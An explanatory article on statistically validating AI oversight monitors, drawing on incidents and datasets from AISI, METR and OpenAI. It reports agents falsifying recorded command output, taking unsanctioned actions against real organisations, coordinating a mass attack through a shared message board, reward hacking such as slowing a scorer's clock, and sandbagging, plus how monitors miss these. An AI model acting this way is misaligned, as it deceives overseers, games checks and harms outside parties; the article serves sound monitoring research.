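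The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, to search the final set of about 1,300 transcripts. Their first search for deception missed agents falsifying the recorded output of their own commands. A later search for tampering found at least 96 successful cases. The falsified outputs they found were small tests and easy to spot. But if an agent can alter its transcript, an audit that reads the transcript may give the wrong reference label, and so may every repeat of that audit.

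### Actions, runs and events

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge by agents using seven models. In 10 of these runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, such as trying to get malicious code into a public software project.

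AISI's count is less exposed to verification bias than most because the team reviewed all 122 runs. A network alert led them to one run, and the wider review found the other nine. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that the runs contained over 212,000 messages. The team therefore combined automated scanning with expert analysis, which could still have missed something. AISI is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

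If a team replays these records through its monitor and the monitor flags all 10 runs, the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. Counting the 19 actions instead would raise the bound to 85%, but several actions by one agent in one run are not independent tests of the monitor.

AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and arose mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The 10 runs are not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Nine of the 10 also used the same model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

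The Hugging Face attack makes the difference much larger. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Here are the bounds for a monitor that caught everything:

| What counts as one failure | Failures | Sensitivity is above |
|---|---|---|
| An action in AISI's tests | 19 | 85% |
| A run in AISI's tests | 10 | 74% |
| AISI's incident as a whole | 1 | 5% |
| An agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | 99.5% |
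| The Hugging Face attack as a whole | 1 | 5% |

The 5% figures apply to a claim about the next incident. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one internal research model. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and all could reach the same software store, which they turned into the message board. They also gave each other work, and in a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine whose assignments traced back to a single coordinator. The design effect for such a group could be close to its size.

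The 700 agents are more useful for studying how soon a monitor would have raised an alarm. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board. If a monitor had a 10% chance of flagging each of 50 agents, and its misses were independent, it would have had a more than 99% chance of flagging at least one. But the monitor may miss all the copies of one model doing similar things for the same reason, so the real chance could be much lower. Running the monitor on the transcripts in order would test this for one event.

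Lists of incidents add variety but have a selection problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of agents escaping from a test environment, falsifying results or working against what their users wanted. These cases aren't a random sample, because an incident gets onto the list only if somebody notices it. If they were a random sample of independent failures, a monitor that flagged all 44 would have a sensitivity above 93%. The list also doesn't include the number of uneventful runs, so it can't be used to estimate prevalence.

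### METR's reviewed transcripts

For a larger supply of reviewed cases, a team can use MALT, a dataset that METR built to test monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, from 21 models and 403 tasks:

| Type of transcript | Number | Reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Natural examples of suspicious behaviour | 171 | Yes |
| Behaviour that METR prompted | 1,505 | Yes |
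| Harmless | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | No |

METR found the natural examples by looking for implausible scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using models to sort transcripts. People then checked each example. The natural examples include 103 cases of reward hacking and 32 in which an agent gave up with plenty of resources left.

Based on the reviewed transcripts, METR estimates that 6% of the transcripts presumed harmless are mislabelled. If every error is an overlooked case, that is about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of natural examples METR found. A perfect monitor tested on the unreviewed transcripts would then appear to have a 6% false-alarm rate. METR avoids this problem by reporting monitor results only on reviewed transcripts.

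A team can use METR's transcripts to measure its monitor's sensitivity to the kinds of failure that METR's searches found, and its specificity on the 1,014 harmless transcripts. Because of how METR selected the transcripts, the team can't use them to estimate how common the failures are or what share of its monitor's flags would be correct in use. METR warns against treating the frequencies as base rates. If the monitor resembles the models that helped to find the examples, it will tend to catch the same cases, so its measured sensitivity will be too high.

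The best monitors METR tested caught 87% of reward hacking at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If that figure comes from the 103 natural examples and they are independent, its 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 92%. METR chose 5% because its staff could review that many false alarms during an evaluation. On 100,000 deployment transcripts, that rate would produce about 5,000 false alarms.

The same monitors detected 78% of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. This figure is weaker evidence about real failures because nearly all the examples were prompted. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, then had another model remove references to the instructions from Claude's written reasoning. METR found no severe natural cases for comparison. Hiding the written reasoning from the monitors made them worse at detecting sandbagging but hardly affected their detection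 of reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code.

METR had also noticed that monitors in its earlier evaluations failed to flag some obvious reward hacks that staff found in other ways. In one transcript, an agent that had to speed up a program instead slowed the scorer's clock by a factor of 1,000. The monitor gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10.

### When the model changes

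A monitor that works on one model may not work on its successor, even if the monitor is unchanged. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues studied this at OpenAI for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They define monitorability, which depends on both the model and the monitor, as how accurately the monitor can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour.

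Their measure is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. The measure doesn't change with prevalence, so it can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. But it gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate equal weight. In the earlier comparison of two monitors, the one with 90% sensitivity and specificity would score 0.81, and the one with 98% sensitivity and 60% specificity would score 0.59. A team for which one miss is worse than 100 false alarms should still choose the second.

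The evaluations obtain reference labels in three ways:

- Some add a hint to a question and ask whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer.
- Others use problems with only a few possible solution methods and ask whether the monitor can identify one of them in the reasoning.
- The rest use situations where the outcome reveals what the model did, such as an impossible coding task that it can pass only by cheating.

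The first kind has a generous scoring rule, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. For example, a model might pick the hinted option on a four-option question 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of every 85 such answers, so a monitor that flags 60 of them scores 100% for sensitivity. In Guan and colleagues' example, the model actually follows the hint in 80 of the 85, so that monitor's true sensitivity could be 75% or less.

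GPT-5 Thinking was the monitor throughout. On tasks without tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest, while o3-mini and GPT-5 scored highest relative to the length of their reasoning. Scores tended to rise as reasoning got longer, so a team that shortens a model's reasoning to save money could lower the monitor's sensitivity without retraining anything. Reinforcement learning at the scale the researchers tested had no material effect on scores, so more training doesn't always make a validation out of date.

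Some of the monitor's apparent errors came from the audit's labels. In the third kind of evaluation, the only misses the researchers found outside one group of tasks seemed to come from wrong reference labels. Monitors also flagged models that had tried and failed to carry out a harmful task, and the labels counted these flags as false alarms. Correcting such labels is reasonable, but, as with repeated audits, a team should also check the labels that agree with the monitor.

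### A decline that was only noise

Monitorability can also appear to change because there are too few failures. The first paper had reported that scores on a sandbagging test fell late in a reinforcement learning run, as if the model had begun to hide its reasoning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the fall to how they had selected the test problems.

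The researchers sampled 30 answers to each problem with the incentive to sandbag and 30 without it, and kept every problem on which the incentive seemed to have some effect. As training went on, the model mostly stopped sandbagging. But when an incentive has no effect, chance alone will make it seem to have one on nearly half of the problems. The monitor was therefore marked wrong for not detecting sandbagging on problems where none had happened.

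The new method splits each problem's answers at random, using 60% to test whether the effect is significantly above zero and the other 40% to score the monitor. Out of 1,000 problems with no effect, roughly 25 would now qualify, compared with nearly 500 before. The monitor is scored on separate answers because, when a problem qualifies by luck, the answers that qualified it will make its effect look larger than it is.

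After this change, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, and Guan and colleagues no longer report a score for those steps. The model had stopped producing the behaviour that the monitor was supposed to detect, so the later data don't show whether the monitor's performance declined.

This will happen more often if models become better behaved. The researchers hope that harmless properties, such as which theorem a model used, can serve as partial surrogates for misbehaviour. Showing that these surrogates predict how well a monitor detects misbehaviour would take evidence from many models.

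### What a published score needs

OpenAI has added monitorability results to its system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) for o3, GPT-5 thinking, GPT-5.2 thinking and GPT-5.4 thinking. It has promised to include them for future frontier reasoning models as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains important to its safety strategy. Results from several models can show whether a monitor's performance is changing, if the evaluations and the monitor stay the same.

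The number of failures behind each score matters as much as the score. In the results published with the open-source evaluations, Guan and colleagues leave out the second and third kinds of evaluation when there are fewer than three positive cases. Three is a very low minimum, because even if a monitor catches all three, the lower bound on its sensitivity is only 37%. A reader needs to know how many positives there were, whether they came from separate problems, and whether anyone reviewed a random sample of unflagged cases.

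Detecting a large drop in a monitor's sensitivity takes fewer failures than the original validation did. Suppose a monitor caught 95% of failures on the old model, and the team tests it on 27 independent failures from the new one, treating four or more misses as a warning. The chance of a warning is about 4% if sensitivity is still 95% and about 82% if it has dropped to 80%. The team has to find the 27 failures without using the monitor, which takes about 27,000 random audits at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.
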